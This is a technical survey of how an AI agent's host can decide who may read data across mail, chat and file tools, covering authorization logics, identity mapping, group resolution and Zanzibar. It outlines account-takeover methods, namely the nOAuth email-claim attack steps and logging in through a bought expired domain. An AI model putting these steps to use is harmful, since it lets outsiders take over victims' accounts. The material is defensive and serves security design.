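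The flow-limited authorization model, FLAM, closes the loophole by labelling the links. A link's label shows who may know about the link and who vouches for it. When a system checks whether Rival may read Acme's data, it also sets a minimum integrity for the evidence. Bob's link has only Bob's integrity, so the system can't use it as evidence about Acme's policy. Forged links fail for the same reason. A malicious machine may store a statement that it acts for everybody and mark that statement as fully trusted, but FLAM doesn't give a link more weight than it gives the machines that supplied it.

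FLAM also has *owned principals*. Acme:Bob is Bob as Acme sees him, and Acme controls his links. If Acme's files name Acme:Bob as a reader, the accounts that Bob registers for himself don't count as Acme:Bob until Acme accepts them. This suits a workplace, where the employer usually owns the files and should decide which chat account belongs to Bob.

Changing a label too early can also do harm. Suppose Bob copies Acme's client list into a file whose label names Bob as the reader instead of Emp. The relabelling is legal while he works there. If Acme later fires him and removes him from Emp, he loses access to the original list but not to his copy. Arden and colleagues call this a poaching attack. A host can cause the same problem by accident if it replaces "the finance group" in a label with a list of the group's current members, because anyone who later leaves the group stays on the list.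 FLAM blocks poaching by also tracking who influenced the decision to relabel, so Bob can't request the change on his own authority.

### Links that reveal secrets

Checking a link can leak information even if the host never sends the data. Suppose an agent looks up an outside lawyer's chat ID only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit. If the lookup goes to a directory run by another company, that company may learn about the lawsuit from the request. FLAM therefore labels the query too. A machine may help answer it only if the system trusts that machine with the query's secrets and with the accuracy of the answer.

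The answer can be sensitive as well. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2020), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, note that access decisions often depend on private records such as membership lists. Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2020), in *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, give the example of a social network where only Bob's friends may see his photos or his friend list. If Alice asks for a photo and the service refuses, she learns that she isn't on the list, which she wasn't supposed to know. In a company, an agent that reports "blocked because Chen isn't in the layoffs group" reveals that the group exists and that Chen isn't in it.

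Arden and colleagues proved that FLAM enforces a property called robust authorization, and checked the proof with Coq (now called Rocq). Roughly, nobody can influence an answer beyond their authority, and answering a query doesn't send secrets to a machine that shouldn't have them. They also built a prototype and used it to run a detailed system of workplace roles, in which untrusted users couldn't discover secret role memberships by making queries. Failed queries take the longest, since the program has to try every possible argument before it gives up. An agent would face this delay most often when it couldn't match two accounts.

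FLAFOL, a logic developed by Hirsch and colleagues, treats a link as something a principal believes and attaches a label to each belief. Bob's statement that Alice is his friend might have the label Friends, in which case the service can't use it to justify a public answer. With that label alone, the service can prove neither that it should show Alice the photo nor that it should refuse. Bob needs a looser policy, such as one that lets people find out whether they themselves are on the list. Hirsch and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for FLAFOL, which Arden and colleagues had left open for FLAM. If Bob shares his beliefs only with his friends, changing his friend list can't change what Alice can conclude.

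FLAFOL can also reason with "or", which would help a host that has only narrowed down who owns an account. In one example, a hospital clerk doesn't know which of two insurers covers a patient. The second insurer has a contract that makes the first pay part of a large bill, so the first may help determine the bill in either case. A host could use similar reasoning about a chat account that belongs to either Chen Li or Chen Wu. It can send the account a file without finding out which of them owns it, provided both may read the file. A simple table of matching accounts can't record that the owner is one of two people, so a host relying on it would have to block the file even when both may read it.

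### Links for reading only

An ordinary acts-for link transfers every power. If the chat account U9032 acts for ben@firm.example, it can read whatever Ben's mailbox may read, but it can also approve releases in Ben's name, and text from it counts as Ben's. A reader check needs only the power to read. Lampson and colleagues suggested narrower relations that cover only reading, as did Myers and Liskov.

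Ren, Acay and Myers (2025) define such narrower links in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)*. They give each label one part for confidentiality and another for integrity, and keep a separate list of links for each. If Alice delegates her confidentiality to Bob, he may observe everything she can see. If she delegates her integrity to him, she trusts that nobody has maliciously changed the information he accepts. She can delegate either one without the other.

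They define each link by the attackers it rules out. An attacker who controls *p* also controls every principal for which *p* acts. If we consider only confidentiality and Ben's two accounts, there are four cases to defend against without any links: the attacker controls neither account, only the mailbox, only the chat account, or both. The link U9032 ≽ ben@firm.example removes the case in which the attacker controls only the chat account, since anyone with that account can now also read Ben's emails. A link in the other direction removes the case in which the attacker controls only the mailbox. With both links, the attacker controls either both accounts or neither.

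Ren and colleagues express this as more delegation meaning fewer attackers, and they prove that adding links never makes a secure program count as insecure. This carries a risk for a host, because an added link can only make an audience check easier to pass, and it does so by assuming that a kind of theft won't happen, when it could. If someone steals the chat session on Ben's tablet, the check will still pass and the host will send them his emails.

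Integrity links can affect confidentiality too. Ren and colleagues use a classic puzzle in which Alice and Bob want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The result depends on both people's secrets, and either person could have tampered with it. Ren and colleagues' rules allow a release only if the data is at least as trustworthy as it is secret, so the program can't release the result. Adding the line `assume Alice = Bob for integrity` means that each person trusts the other's input, which allows the release. Similarly, a link that lets Ben's chat account act for his mailbox could help an attacker with the tablet trigger a release. A link that covers only confidentiality would avoid this.

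Read-only links aren't always enough, however. Arden and colleagues require Acme to trust Bob's integrity as well as his right to read before it relabels data as his, because Bob decides where data with his label goes next. This matters if the data stays inside a system that keeps enforcing its labels. An ordinary chat message leaves that system once the service delivers it, and no label can then stop Ben from copying it.

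Their puzzle also shows a practical advantage of keeping links separate from labels. In the older version of the program, every label has to list whom each person trusts, so adding a third participant, Chuck, means editing every label. With a separate list of links, the programmer adds two lines and leaves the existing labels alone. An agent's host could add a new code-hosting tool in the same way, by linking its logins to known accounts, without changing the reader sets on old emails. However, the analysis assumes a fixed list of links, so unlike FLAM, it doesn't deal with what happens when an account changes hands.

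### What the models need from people and tools

These models can express an identity link more precisely than a table that pairs email addresses with chat IDs. A host could record that U9032 may read what ben@firm.example may read, for confidentiality only, on the firm's authority, until the end of the month. It could also work out which messages the link lets U9032 read.

The models provide no way to discover that U9032 is Ben's account. Myers and Liskov assume a reliable way of authenticating people, and Rivest and Lampson leave the decision to human judgment. FLAM can trace a link to the firm that vouched for it, but if the firm's administrator picked the wrong Chen from a list, every later step will rely on the wrong link. Signing the link doesn't help, because a signature doesn't show that the link is correct.

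Most of the designs also depend on cooperation from the companies that run the tools. To use SDSI's names, the chat and mail services would have to sign statements about their accounts, and Ana would need a key that those statements could refer to. For FLAM, the machines that store links have to label them and follow FLAM's rules when answering queries. For the owner-based labels, somebody has to decide who owns a chat message or a shared spreadsheet, but a tool may supply only a list of readers.

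A host could adopt some of this without a public key for every user or any change to the chat service. It could keep a list of one-way links, each with its approver's name and an expiry date, and apply them before every audience check. Because of the delegation loophole, the host would also be wise to let the employer, and not just the account holder, approve links for company data. Somebody would still have to produce evidence for each link that the account belongs to the right person.

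## Deciding that two accounts belong to the same person

Enterprise search products have needed this kind of evidence for years. They let employees search the company's files, tickets and messages in one place, and must leave out whatever an employee couldn't open in the original system. The permissions identify the employee by their name in that system, but the employee signs in to the search product under a different name.

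### How enterprise search translates permissions

Google Cloud Search keeps an access control list (ACL) with each item it indexes, and every entry on that list has to lead to a Google account or group. Many of the systems it covers have no record of anyone's Google account. Google's *Sync different identity systems* describes how a company bridges the gap:

1. An administrator creates an *identity source* for each kind of outside identifier, such as Windows login names.
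2. A program called an identity connector copies those identifiers into the company's Google directory and attaches each one to an account.
3. A content connector crawls the outside system and sends Google each item with its ACL, written in the outside system's identifiers.
4. Cloud Search resolves the identifiers to Google accounts. Until they resolve, users can't see the item in search results.

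In Google's example, Ann's address is ann@example.com, but her identifier is `example\ann` in one system and 1001 in another. A content connector may use any of the three. Cloud Search stores each outside identifier with the name of its identity source, so it would not accidentally match user 1001 in a third system to Ann.

The safe choice is to hide an item from readers until the software can identify them. Google's sample code for files on a Unix server does hide a file, by returning an empty ACL, if it can't read the file's permissions. But it takes a risk with files that are open to "others", which on Unix means every account on that machine except the file's owner and members of its group. The sample opens these files to everyone in the organization. If only twenty engineers have accounts on the machine, the rest of the company would gain access through search.

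Gemini Enterprise, a newer Google product that answers questions from company data, matches accounts with an imported table. Google Cloud's *Map external identities* gives the example of an employee who is JaneDoe@example.com in the company's identity provider (the service through which employees sign in) and JDoe in an application that the company built itself. The identity provider may have no record of the name JDoe, so an administrator has to supply it. One import can contain up to 500,000 pairs of identifiers. Google Cloud recommends importing a group's ID instead of its name, because the name may change.

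Each row of the table works like a one-way acts-for link, giving the user whatever reading rights the external identity has. It doesn't record that the two accounts belong to the same person. In Google Cloud's sample, an external identity called Ext2 appears beside two different users because Ext2 is a group and both are members. If an agent's host reused the table as a list of matching accounts, it could treat both users as Ext2 and wrongly merge them.

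If an administrator removes or changes a mapping in Cloud Search, the old mapping still applies until somebody reindexes the affected items. Gemini Enterprise evaluates external identities when a user searches, so a correction there should take effect sooner.

Matching accounts is harder for an agent than for a search product. A search product's only audience is the person who just signed in, so it needs to translate only the IDs of the people allowed to read the data. When Ana's agent posts in a channel, the audience may be forty people who have never signed in to the agent and for whom it has only chat IDs. The agent's host could use the search product's table to identify them. But if an ID isn't in the table, the host has to count it as an unknown person in the audience, whereas the search product can ignore it.

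### Accounts that the mapping misses

Other vendors document gaps in their mappings. ServiceNow, whose software runs IT support and other internal services, has connectors that bring outside content into its search. *Review user mappings for an external content connector* explains that the connector for Confluence, a shared wiki, maps only people who have made their email address visible to everyone, which each person has to do themselves. In the March 2025 version, the Slack connector didn't retrieve user or group permissions, so the product had no Slack mappings that a host could reuse.

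ServiceNow's connectors match people by email address unless an administrator chooses another field. The administrator can also write a short script to convert one kind of name into another. ServiceNow's *Configure user permission settings for an external content connector* gives a script that turns `beth.anglin` into `beth.anglin@example.com` by adding the company's domain. This works if the company issued the usernames and addresses together. But suppose the other system gave the username `chen` to Chen Wu, the guest from the finance-file example, while `chen@example.com` belongs to an employee. The script would give Chen Wu's permissions to the employee.

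A built-in test lets the administrator try a sample name. It reports a match if exactly one user fits, no match if nobody does, and an inconclusive result if several do. For `chen` it would report a match, because exactly one user has that address, but it can't detect whether that user is the wrong person.

Salesforce's *Review Agentforce Coworker User Mapping (Beta)* describes a user mapping close to what an agent needs. When a company turns on Agentforce Coworker, an AI assistant, Salesforce automatically matches people's accounts across its own customer database, Slack and Google Drive. By default it matches them by either email address or *federated ID*, which comes from the company's identity provider. An administrator can look up a user and see which name and address the mapping relied on.

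People from outside the organization are still hard to match. Onna, a product that collects and preserves company records, also links accounts by email address. According to Reveal's *Identity Mapping* (2024), Onna doesn't support people who joined the customer's Slack channels from another organization. Slack normally hides those people's addresses, so matching by email would be difficult anyway. Onna also stops updating identities from a source when its login credentials for that source expire. New employees are then missing from the mapping, which only blocks work, but the host also wouldn't detect that an old account now belonged to someone else.

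### Identifiers made for matching

Most of these products rely on email because it is usually the only identifier that two services have in common, although standards bodies have designed better ones.

OpenID Connect is a standard that lets people sign in to an application with an account they have elsewhere, such as with Google or their employer. The organization that holds the account, called the identity provider, sends the application statements about the user, called claims. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* defines one claim for the *issuer*, meaning the identity provider, and another for the *subject*, a string that the provider assigns to the user and may never give to anyone else. The subject is guaranteed to be unique only within its issuer, so an application needs both claims to identify a user.

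The pair is the only identifier an application can rely on. The standard forbids applications from using an email address, phone number, username or name as a unique identifier, because a provider may give one user's old address to another. In May 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published the same specification as its own recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

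A matching issuer and subject from the mail service and the chat service would be excellent evidence that two accounts belong to one person, but a host rarely has it. An application receives a person's issuer and subject when that person signs in to it, so Ana's agent receives only Ana's. The list of people in a Slack channel contains Slack's own IDs instead.

Some providers also prevent matching on purpose. They give each application a different subject for the same user, known as a *pairwise* identifier, so that applications can't combine what they know about someone without permission. One method in the standard is

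subject = SHA-256(sector ‖ account ‖ salt).

Here the sector is usually the application's web domain, the account is the provider's internal ID for the user, the salt is a secret that only the provider knows, and ‖ joins the strings. SHA-256 is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The mail and chat applications have different sectors, so they get unrelated strings for Ben that only the provider can connect. Websites run by the same organization may share a sector, which could help a company match accounts across its own tools but not across those of unrelated vendors.

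A company's directory can use SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, to create, update or disable staff accounts on outside services. Each service gives every account its own `id`, and the directory may add an `externalId`, its own identifier for the person. Suppose the directory identifies Ben as 2207 and sends that value to both the chat service and the code host. The host can then match his two accounts without comparing addresses. The standard limits the meaning of an `externalId` to the organization that supplied it, so another company's 2207 refers to a different person.

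This is better evidence than any later comparison of names, because the directory recorded the link when it created the account. But the field is optional, and services generally let only administrators read their SCIM records. A company's directory also doesn't record accounts it doesn't manage, which may include a developer's personal GitHub login and the mailbox of Dana, the outside auditor.

A host also needs a way to write down which kind of identifier it has. Backman, Scurtescu and Jain, in *RFC 9493*, define a small structure for this, in which a `format` field says how to interpret the rest. They designed it for security alerts that services send one another, but they intend it for general use. Four of its eight formats would cover most of Ben's identifiers:

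| Format | Invented example | Includes its namespace? |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | ben@firm.example | Yes, the domain |
| `iss_sub` | login.firm.example and 145234573 | Yes, the issuer |
| `opaque` | U9032 | No |
| `aliases` | A list of several identifiers | Depends on the entries |

The `opaque` format is a poor fit for Slack because Slack user IDs are meaningful only within one workspace. Also, none of the formats shows what kind of principal an identifier refers to. An identifier marked `email` might refer to a person, a shared mailbox or a group, and the software has to find out which some other way.

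The `aliases` format comes closest to an identity mapping. A sender uses this format when it can't determine which identifier the recipient will recognize, and every entry must refer to the same principal. The recipient can't verify this from the list alone. If a malicious server listed its operator's address beside Ben's, a host that accepted the list would treat the operator and Ben as the same person.

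Backman and colleagues warn that an alias list also reveals to the recipient which identifiers belong to the same person, so the recipient can combine its records about them. They advise sending several identifiers at once only when the recipient already knows of the connection or the task requires it. An agent that attached full alias lists to its messages would gradually give every tool a directory of the staff's other accounts.

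### What goes wrong with email as the key

An email address is a reasonable starting point because most employees have one, people recognize it, and a company controls the addresses in its own domain. The worst failures occur when software treats an address in somebody's profile as proof of who they are.

In June 2023 the security company Descope published a flaw of this kind, which it named nOAuth. It affected applications that offered "Log in with Microsoft" and identified users by their email addresses. The attack needed very little:

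1. The attacker set up an organization in Azure AD, as Entra ID was then called, and became its administrator.
2. The attacker typed the victim's address into the email field of an account there. Microsoft didn't check who owned the address.
3. The attacker used that account to log in to a vulnerable application, which received the victim's address as a claim.
4. The application found an existing user with that address, treated the two accounts as one, and gave the attacker control of the victim's account.

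The victim didn't need a Microsoft account. Microsoft's documentation already advised against using the email claim as an identifier. But when Descope tried the attack on hundreds of websites and applications, it found quite a few vulnerable, including a design app with millions of monthly users. Two companies that provide login systems to other businesses were also merging accounts without a further check. Both fixed the problem within days.

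Microsoft then gave developers a claim that indicates whether the owner of the email's domain has been verified, and a setting that removes unverified addresses, but applications still had to use them. MITRE's *CVE-2024-21632* (2024) records the same weakness in a code library for Microsoft logins, whose versions before 2.0.0 didn't validate the address.

Eric Woodruff of the security firm Semperis later tested 104 applications and found nine vulnerable. In October and November 2025, Woodruff and colleagues tested another 38 and found two more, for a total of 11 out of 142, or about 8%. A company that uses a vulnerable application can't defend itself, because the mistake is in the vendor's code. Woodruff told SecurityWeek that some early reports had wrongly described nOAuth as fixed, when Microsoft had only told developers how to prevent it.

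A host that compares email addresses across tools could make the same mistake even when no login is involved. Suppose a chat service lets guests type any address into their profiles, and one guest enters Ben's address, ben@firm.example. When Ana's agent is about to post something that only she and Ben may read, the host finds Ben's address in the guest's profile and allows the guest to read the post. Before using an address, the host therefore needs to check whether the service has verified it, and how.

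Even a verified email address can later pass to a different person. Truffle Security's *Millions at Risk Due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (2025) describes buying the domain of a startup that had shut down. The new owner of such a domain can recreate former employees' email accounts and use them to "Sign in with Google". With one purchased domain, Truffle Security got into old employee accounts on Slack, ChatGPT, Notion and Zoom, and into HR systems that held social security numbers, though it couldn't read the old emails. Every address was genuine and the person using it controlled it, but that person was no longer the employee.

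Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk* reports that Google heard about the problem in September 2024. Google first replied that the login was working as intended. Candid.Technology's *Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk* reports Google's later advice that companies should close down their domains properly and that applications should identify users by subject. The OpenID Foundation also recommends identifying users by subject. This helps an application recognize its own users, but it doesn't help a host that has only an address from a file's permission list. If Dana's auditing firm closed and a stranger bought audit.example, the finance file would still list dana@audit.example as a reader, and an agent would email the stranger a summary.

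Some software has rules about when to link accounts, which are meant to manage these risks. Red Hat's *User and external authentication mapping* describes the rules in Ansible Automation Platform, which companies use to run automated tasks on their computers. If exactly one existing account has the new login's email address, the platform links the two. If several do, the sign-in fails. A login without an address gets a new account. Red Hat warns that the platform accepts addresses from identity providers without verifying who owns them, and tells administrators to make sure the provider verifies addresses and restricts changes to them. The platform normally stops ordinary users from editing their own addresses, and administrators can run a command to find addresses that have changed.

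Refusing ambiguous matches is sensible, but a nOAuth attacker's login matches exactly one account, which is what the attacker wants.

The various failures of email have quite different consequences for a reader check:

| Situation | Kind of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A service hides the address | False split | Blocks work |
| One person uses two addresses | False split | Blocks work |
| A user types in someone else's address | False merge | Can leak data |
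| An address or domain gets a new owner | False merge | Can leak data |
| Several people share a mailbox | False merge | Can leak data |

Normalizing addresses can turn a split into a merge, as with Gmail's dots. Most mail providers ignore capitalization before the @ sign, but Backman and colleagues point out that no standard governs such rules and that a recipient can't find out which ones a provider follows. A host can safely ignore capitalization in the domain, but for the rest of the address it should apply only the rules it knows the provider uses.

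Code repositories are another possible source of addresses, which GitHub profiles often omit. Git, the program that records changes to the code, stores whatever name and address a developer has typed into its settings. The same developer can appear under a work address on one computer and a personal one on another, so researchers who study software projects have to merge these identities before they can count the contributors. An occasional wrong merge only slightly distorts their statistics, but a security check has less room for error, because anyone can publish a change under Ben's name and address.

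### AI agents and identity questions

Language models can use more evidence than a rule that compares addresses, such as a login, a job title and a team that all point to the same employee. Sola Security, which sells an AI agent for security questions, published two tests of its own agent in 2026 that give some idea of how well this works.

*Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on 77 questions about a live company environment that uses AWS (Amazon's cloud service), Okta (an identity provider) and Google Workspace. The agent answers by writing database queries. A typical question is whether any AWS policy allows every action on every resource. Five security experts graded each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). The average was 0.84, and 77% of the answers were fully right. The agent did best on AWS, with 0.95, and worst on Okta,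 with 0.65, though only ten questions covered Okta.

Most of these questions concern one platform at a time, so they test whether an agent can read identity records more than whether it can match them. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) makes matching central, with 50 questions covering eight platforms, including an HR system and GitHub. One question is which people have left the company but still have access to GitHub. The platforms don't share a key, so the agent may have to infer, for instance, that the Okta user j.doe@okta.com and the AWS role JDoe-Dev belong to the same person.

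Yavin and colleagues varied how much help the agent received. It could get descriptions of the database tables, example queries, and a "security graph" that specifies how records on one platform connect to records on another. The results for two of the four models were:

| Help given | Average score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score, Claude Opus 4.8 | Fully right, Opus 4.8 | Completely wrong, Opus 4.8 |
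|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.58 | 44% | 28% |
| Table descriptions | 0.64 | 0.68 | 46% | 10% |
| Descriptions and graph | 0.70 | 0.73 | 50% | 4% |
| Descriptions and examples | 0.72 | 0.76 | 58% | 6% |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.78 | 60% | 4% |

Opus 4.8 with all three kinds of help had the best result in the study. Without help, the models still produced sensible plans, but they often applied them to tables that didn't exist or made wrong assumptions about who was who. All three together also cut exploratory queries by about 70%. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still need some record of which names correspond across platforms.

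The most common failure was an incomplete answer. Opus 4.8 scored 0.94 on the yes-or-no verdict, such as whether any former employees still had access, but only 60% of its full answers were right. It often missed some of the people concerned or cited the wrong supporting records. The agent also tended to connect tables differently from the reference queries. On average, about two thirds of the connections Opus 4.8 made were in the reference, and it found three quarters of the reference's connections. A different connection isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures are only a rough sign of matching errors.

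The scores are hard to interpret for several reasons. Two language models graded five runs of each question, and the most common of the ten grades became the result. Yavin and colleagues describe a question that counted as fully right even though one grader gave it zero in three of the five runs. Someone who ran that question only once could get one of those failures. In the first benchmark, the model graders had no reference answers and gave the Okta answers 0.83, while the experts gave them 0.65. The second benchmark provided reference answers, which should help, but its paper reports two different scores for GPT 5.5 with full help, 0.69 and 0.74, so small differences between models mean little.

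The reference answers could also contain matching errors. One question asks which GitHub members have no matching employee record. If the reference query compared email addresses, a developer who used a personal address would appear on the list of outsiders, and an agent that correctly identified the developer would lose marks. A human expert reviewed every question, but the paper doesn't measure how many individual accounts the reference queries match correctly.

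An incomplete answer of this kind could defeat an audience check. Suppose the host queries a model for the people in a channel who may not read a file, and the model lists only two of the three. Ana removes those two, and the host posts the summary where the third can read it. Correctly detecting that somebody in the channel lacks access wouldn't be enough to protect the file.

### What an error rate means for a security check

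A single accuracy figure combines false merges with false splits, and only the merges can leak data through a reader check. Imagine a company with 2,000 employees, each of whom has one chat account and one mailbox. Two programs try to match them:

| | Cautious program | Eager program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct links | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Wrong links | 0 | 20 |
| Accounts left unmatched | 100 | 0 |
| Accounts handled correctly | 95% | 99% |

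The eager program is more accurate but less safe. In a channel of forty people picked at random, the chance that at least one has a wrong link is about 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Most of those errors won't leak anything on a given day, but the company sends many messages, and nobody would notice the ones that went through by mistake.

The cautious program has a serious drawback too, because it would make an agent tiresome to use in large channels. With a matching rate of 95%, the chance that a channel of forty contains at least one unmatched person is about 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The host would therefore usually block the post or ask Ana to approve it, even if everyone in the channel may read the value.

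Error rates per *pair* of accounts are even more misleading. With 2,000 chat accounts and 2,000 mailboxes, there are four million possible pairs. A program that wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 non-matching pairs is 99.999% accurate on those pairs but still creates about forty false merges.

All of these calculations treat errors as random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately by finding the one service that doesn't verify addresses, or the one domain that has expired, and using it repeatedly. The nOAuth flaw would rarely have shown up in a test on ordinary users, since few of them enter a stranger's address in their own profile.

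The company would do better to have an administrator review the hundred accounts that the cautious program couldn't match than to let a program guess. The review would probably take a day or two, and every confirmed link would help all later checks. A language model could propose a likely owner for each account and list the evidence, but the host would create a link only after the administrator agreed. The administrator would have to see evidence that the account holder couldn't have typed in, such as a SCIM record, because a well-chosen display name can fool a person as easily as a program.

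The host has direct evidence that Ana controls both her mailbox and her chat account, because she has to sign in to each before the agent can use it. That evidence is enough that the host could safely send emails from her mailbox to a chat that only she can read. The host has no such evidence for Ben, who may never have used the agent.

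## Groups, links and bots: readers that stand for other readers

Even if the host had good evidence for Ben and everyone else and linked all their accounts correctly, many of the entries it gets from tools wouldn't name a person. The finance file in the earlier example lists finance@example.com, a group of three people whose membership can change at any time. Domains, links, mailing lists and bots also stand for other readers, some of whom nobody can list.

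### When to look up a group's members

With early resolution, the host replaces a group with its members as soon as the agent reads a value. With late resolution, it keeps the group's name in the label and looks up membership only when the agent is about to send something.

Whether early or late resolution takes less work depends on what the agent does next. Suppose Alice's agent reads fifty files that a group of 3,000 employees may open, then posts one summary in a channel of six people. With early resolution, the host fetches 3,000 names, and stores 150,000 entries if each file keeps its own list. With late resolution, the host checks six people against the group, or nobody if the agent never sends anything. Early resolution takes less work when the agent sends many messages based on one small group's data, because the host can reuse the list.

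Late resolution also reveals less of the member list, because a directory can confirm that Bo is in a group without disclosing the other members. Early resolution needs the whole list, which the user may have no right to see. This protection is limited, since someone could still rebuild the list by asking about every colleague in turn. Each lookup also reveals to the directory whom the agent is about to write to. GitHub's MCP server, which replaced reader lists with a marker, leaves this late lookup to its clients.

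### Intersecting two groups

Suppose the agent combines a file that the finance group may read with a plan that the launch group may read. The join is {finance} ∩ {launch}. Comparing the group names as strings gives the empty set, which is safe but blocks every message. The right answer depends on who is in the groups, so the host can't simplify the expression without membership data. Finance consists of Alice, Bo and Chen Li. If launch consists of Bo, Chen Li and Farah, then Bo and Chen Li may read the result. If launch consists of Farah alone, nobody may. If launch includes everyone in finance, all of finance may.

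It can store the expression as it stands. Stefan, Russo and colleagues, in *Disjunction Category Labels*, designed a label format that suits this. The confidentiality part of a label is a series of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is a list of principals joined by "or". If Dana may also read the finance file, the combined label is

(finance or Dana) and (launch).

Their format needs no central record of how principals are related. In the code on Hackage, the Haskell package site, a join combines the clauses of both labels and drops any clause that another implies. For example, "(finance) and (finance or Dana)" becomes "(finance)".

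Data may flow to a destination if the destination's label logically implies the data's label. For each clause in the data's label, the destination's label must contain a clause that lists only principals named in the data's clause. A document labeled "(finance) and (launch)" meets this condition for the combined data, so the agent may write there without looking up any group's members. A document labeled "(finance)" fails because nothing in its label covers the launch clause. That refusal would be unnecessary if every finance employee were also in launch, but the host would need the member lists to check.

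When the audience consists of people, the host can test them one at a time. For Bo, it checks whether he is in finance and then whether he is in launch, so it never has to compute the intersection of the two groups. This is the audience check from the decentralized label model, with each member acting for the group.

The format has no "not", so it can't express "everyone except Marco". It also keeps some combinations that plain sets discard. The intersection of the sets {Ana, Ben} and {Ben, Chloe} is {Ben}, but the library keeps both clauses because a program with both Ana's and Chloe's authority would also satisfy them.

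*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two approaches in a system for agents. Its labels contain sets of individual readers, and a deployer can register trusted programs that look up groups in a directory. If a tool supplies no label, APPA records the result as unresolved and lets the agent continue. It determines the missing label only when a check needs it, and blocks the call if it can't determine one. Kravchenko and colleagues designed this for tools without labels, but a host could do the same for a group it hasn't looked up.

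On a benchmark of office tasks, APPA completed 535 of 600 runs, and no attack succeeded. With matched agents without such a guard, attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs. The experiments don't test whether it is better to look up groups early or late.

### Zanzibar and the new enemy problem

Late resolution needs a service that can answer membership questions quickly and correctly. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the one that Google built for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of its other services. Zanzibar stores permissions as short records of the form object#relation@user. With invented names, three of them might be:

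- `doc:budget#viewer@group:finance#member`
- `group:finance#member@alice`
- `group:finance#member@group:payroll#member`

The first record lets every member of finance view the budget. The second puts Alice in finance, and the third puts everyone in payroll in finance too. If Farah is in payroll, Zanzibar follows the third record and then the first to find that she may view the budget. Real records use numbers for people.

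Following long chains of groups is slow, so for some services Zanzibar also keeps a flattened index. To check whether Farah is a member of finance, it compares the groups she directly belongs to with the groups inside finance at any depth. She is a member if the two lists overlap. A single change to the stored records can require tens of thousands of updates to this index, so resolving groups in advance moves much of the work from access checks to membership changes.

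Zanzibar supports both kinds of resolution. A Check request tests whether one user has a relation to an object, as late resolution requires. An Expand request returns everyone who has that relation, as a tree of users and groups combined by union, intersection and exclusion. A Read request returns only the stored records, without applying general rules such as "owners are also viewers". A host that built an audience from Read could therefore leave out a file's owner.

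Zanzibar keeps copies of its records around the world, and a copy can be out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's readers and then asks Charlie to add something to it. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the permissions, Bob can read what Charlie added. In a second example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it. If a server applies the second change without the first, the documents inherit a list of readers that still includes Bob.

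Zanzibar prevents this by giving every permission change a timestamp that respects the order of events. When Charlie saves the document, the application gets a token, called a zookie, that contains the current timestamp, and stores it with the new version. Whenever someone later tries to open that version, the application sends the token back, and Zanzibar uses permissions at least that recent. Those permissions include Bob's removal, because it came before Charlie's edit. Older copies of the permissions are good enough for older content, so most checks don't have to wait for a distant server. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old took a median of about 3 milliseconds, even at the weekly peak.

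An agent's host can't use this solution as is. Zanzibar covers services that share one set of user IDs and one clock, whereas the agent might read from Google and post to Slack. No common token shows whether a change to a Drive group came before or after a change in a Slack channel.

### When membership changes between reading and posting

Suppose Alice's agent handles the budget on a morning when the finance group changes:

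| Time | Event | Members of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the budget | Alice, Bo, Chen Li |
| 9:10 | Bo moves to another department | Alice, Chen Li |
| 9:20 | Farah joins finance | Alice, Chen Li, Farah |
| 9:30 | The agent is about to send a summary | Alice, Chen Li, Farah |

The designs disagree about Bo and Farah because they give "may see" different meanings:

| Design | Who may see the summary | Message to Bo | Message to Farah |
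|---|---|---|---|
| Early resolution | Members when the agent read the file | Allowed | Blocked |
| Late resolution | Members when the agent sends the summary | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both checks | People who were members at both times | Blocked | Blocked |

One argument for early resolution is that Bo could have opened the budget himself at 9:00, though he may not have. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy*, give the example of someone who rents a book and takes notes on half of it. When the rental ends, the system may still show the reader the notes, but not the book. They call this policy persistent because it lets people keep what they have already learned. A shop that must forget a customer's credit card number after a sale needs a transient policy, which doesn't allow this.

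For files, early resolution is looser than the rental rule, since it would give Bo a summary of a file he never opened. It suits email well, because the recipients already have their copies. AuthZed, which sells permission software, quotes Lea Kissner, who helped design Zanzibar, making a similar distinction: access is fairly simple if it is fixed when someone creates the item, as with an email that only its recipient may read, and much harder if the list of readers can change later. A sensible default would be early resolution for email and late resolution for shared files.

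A file's label should also refer to the file's own list of viewers, as `doc:budget#viewer` does. Resolving that label late picks up changes both to the list and to the membership of any group on it. If the label contains only "finance", late resolution finds the group's current members but misses the change if the owner removes the whole group from the budget at 9:15.

The new enemy problem appears if the host saves member lists to avoid repeated lookups. Suppose the host fetches the finance list at 9:00, Bo leaves at 9:10, and Chen Li adds planned job cuts to the budget at 9:15. The agent first reads the file at 9:20, and the host labels it with the saved list. At 9:30 the agent sends Bo a summary that includes the job cuts, which he could never have read in the file. A late check against the same saved list would still let the summary through. The list of readers must be at least as recent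 as the content it protects, and the audience list must be current when the message goes out.

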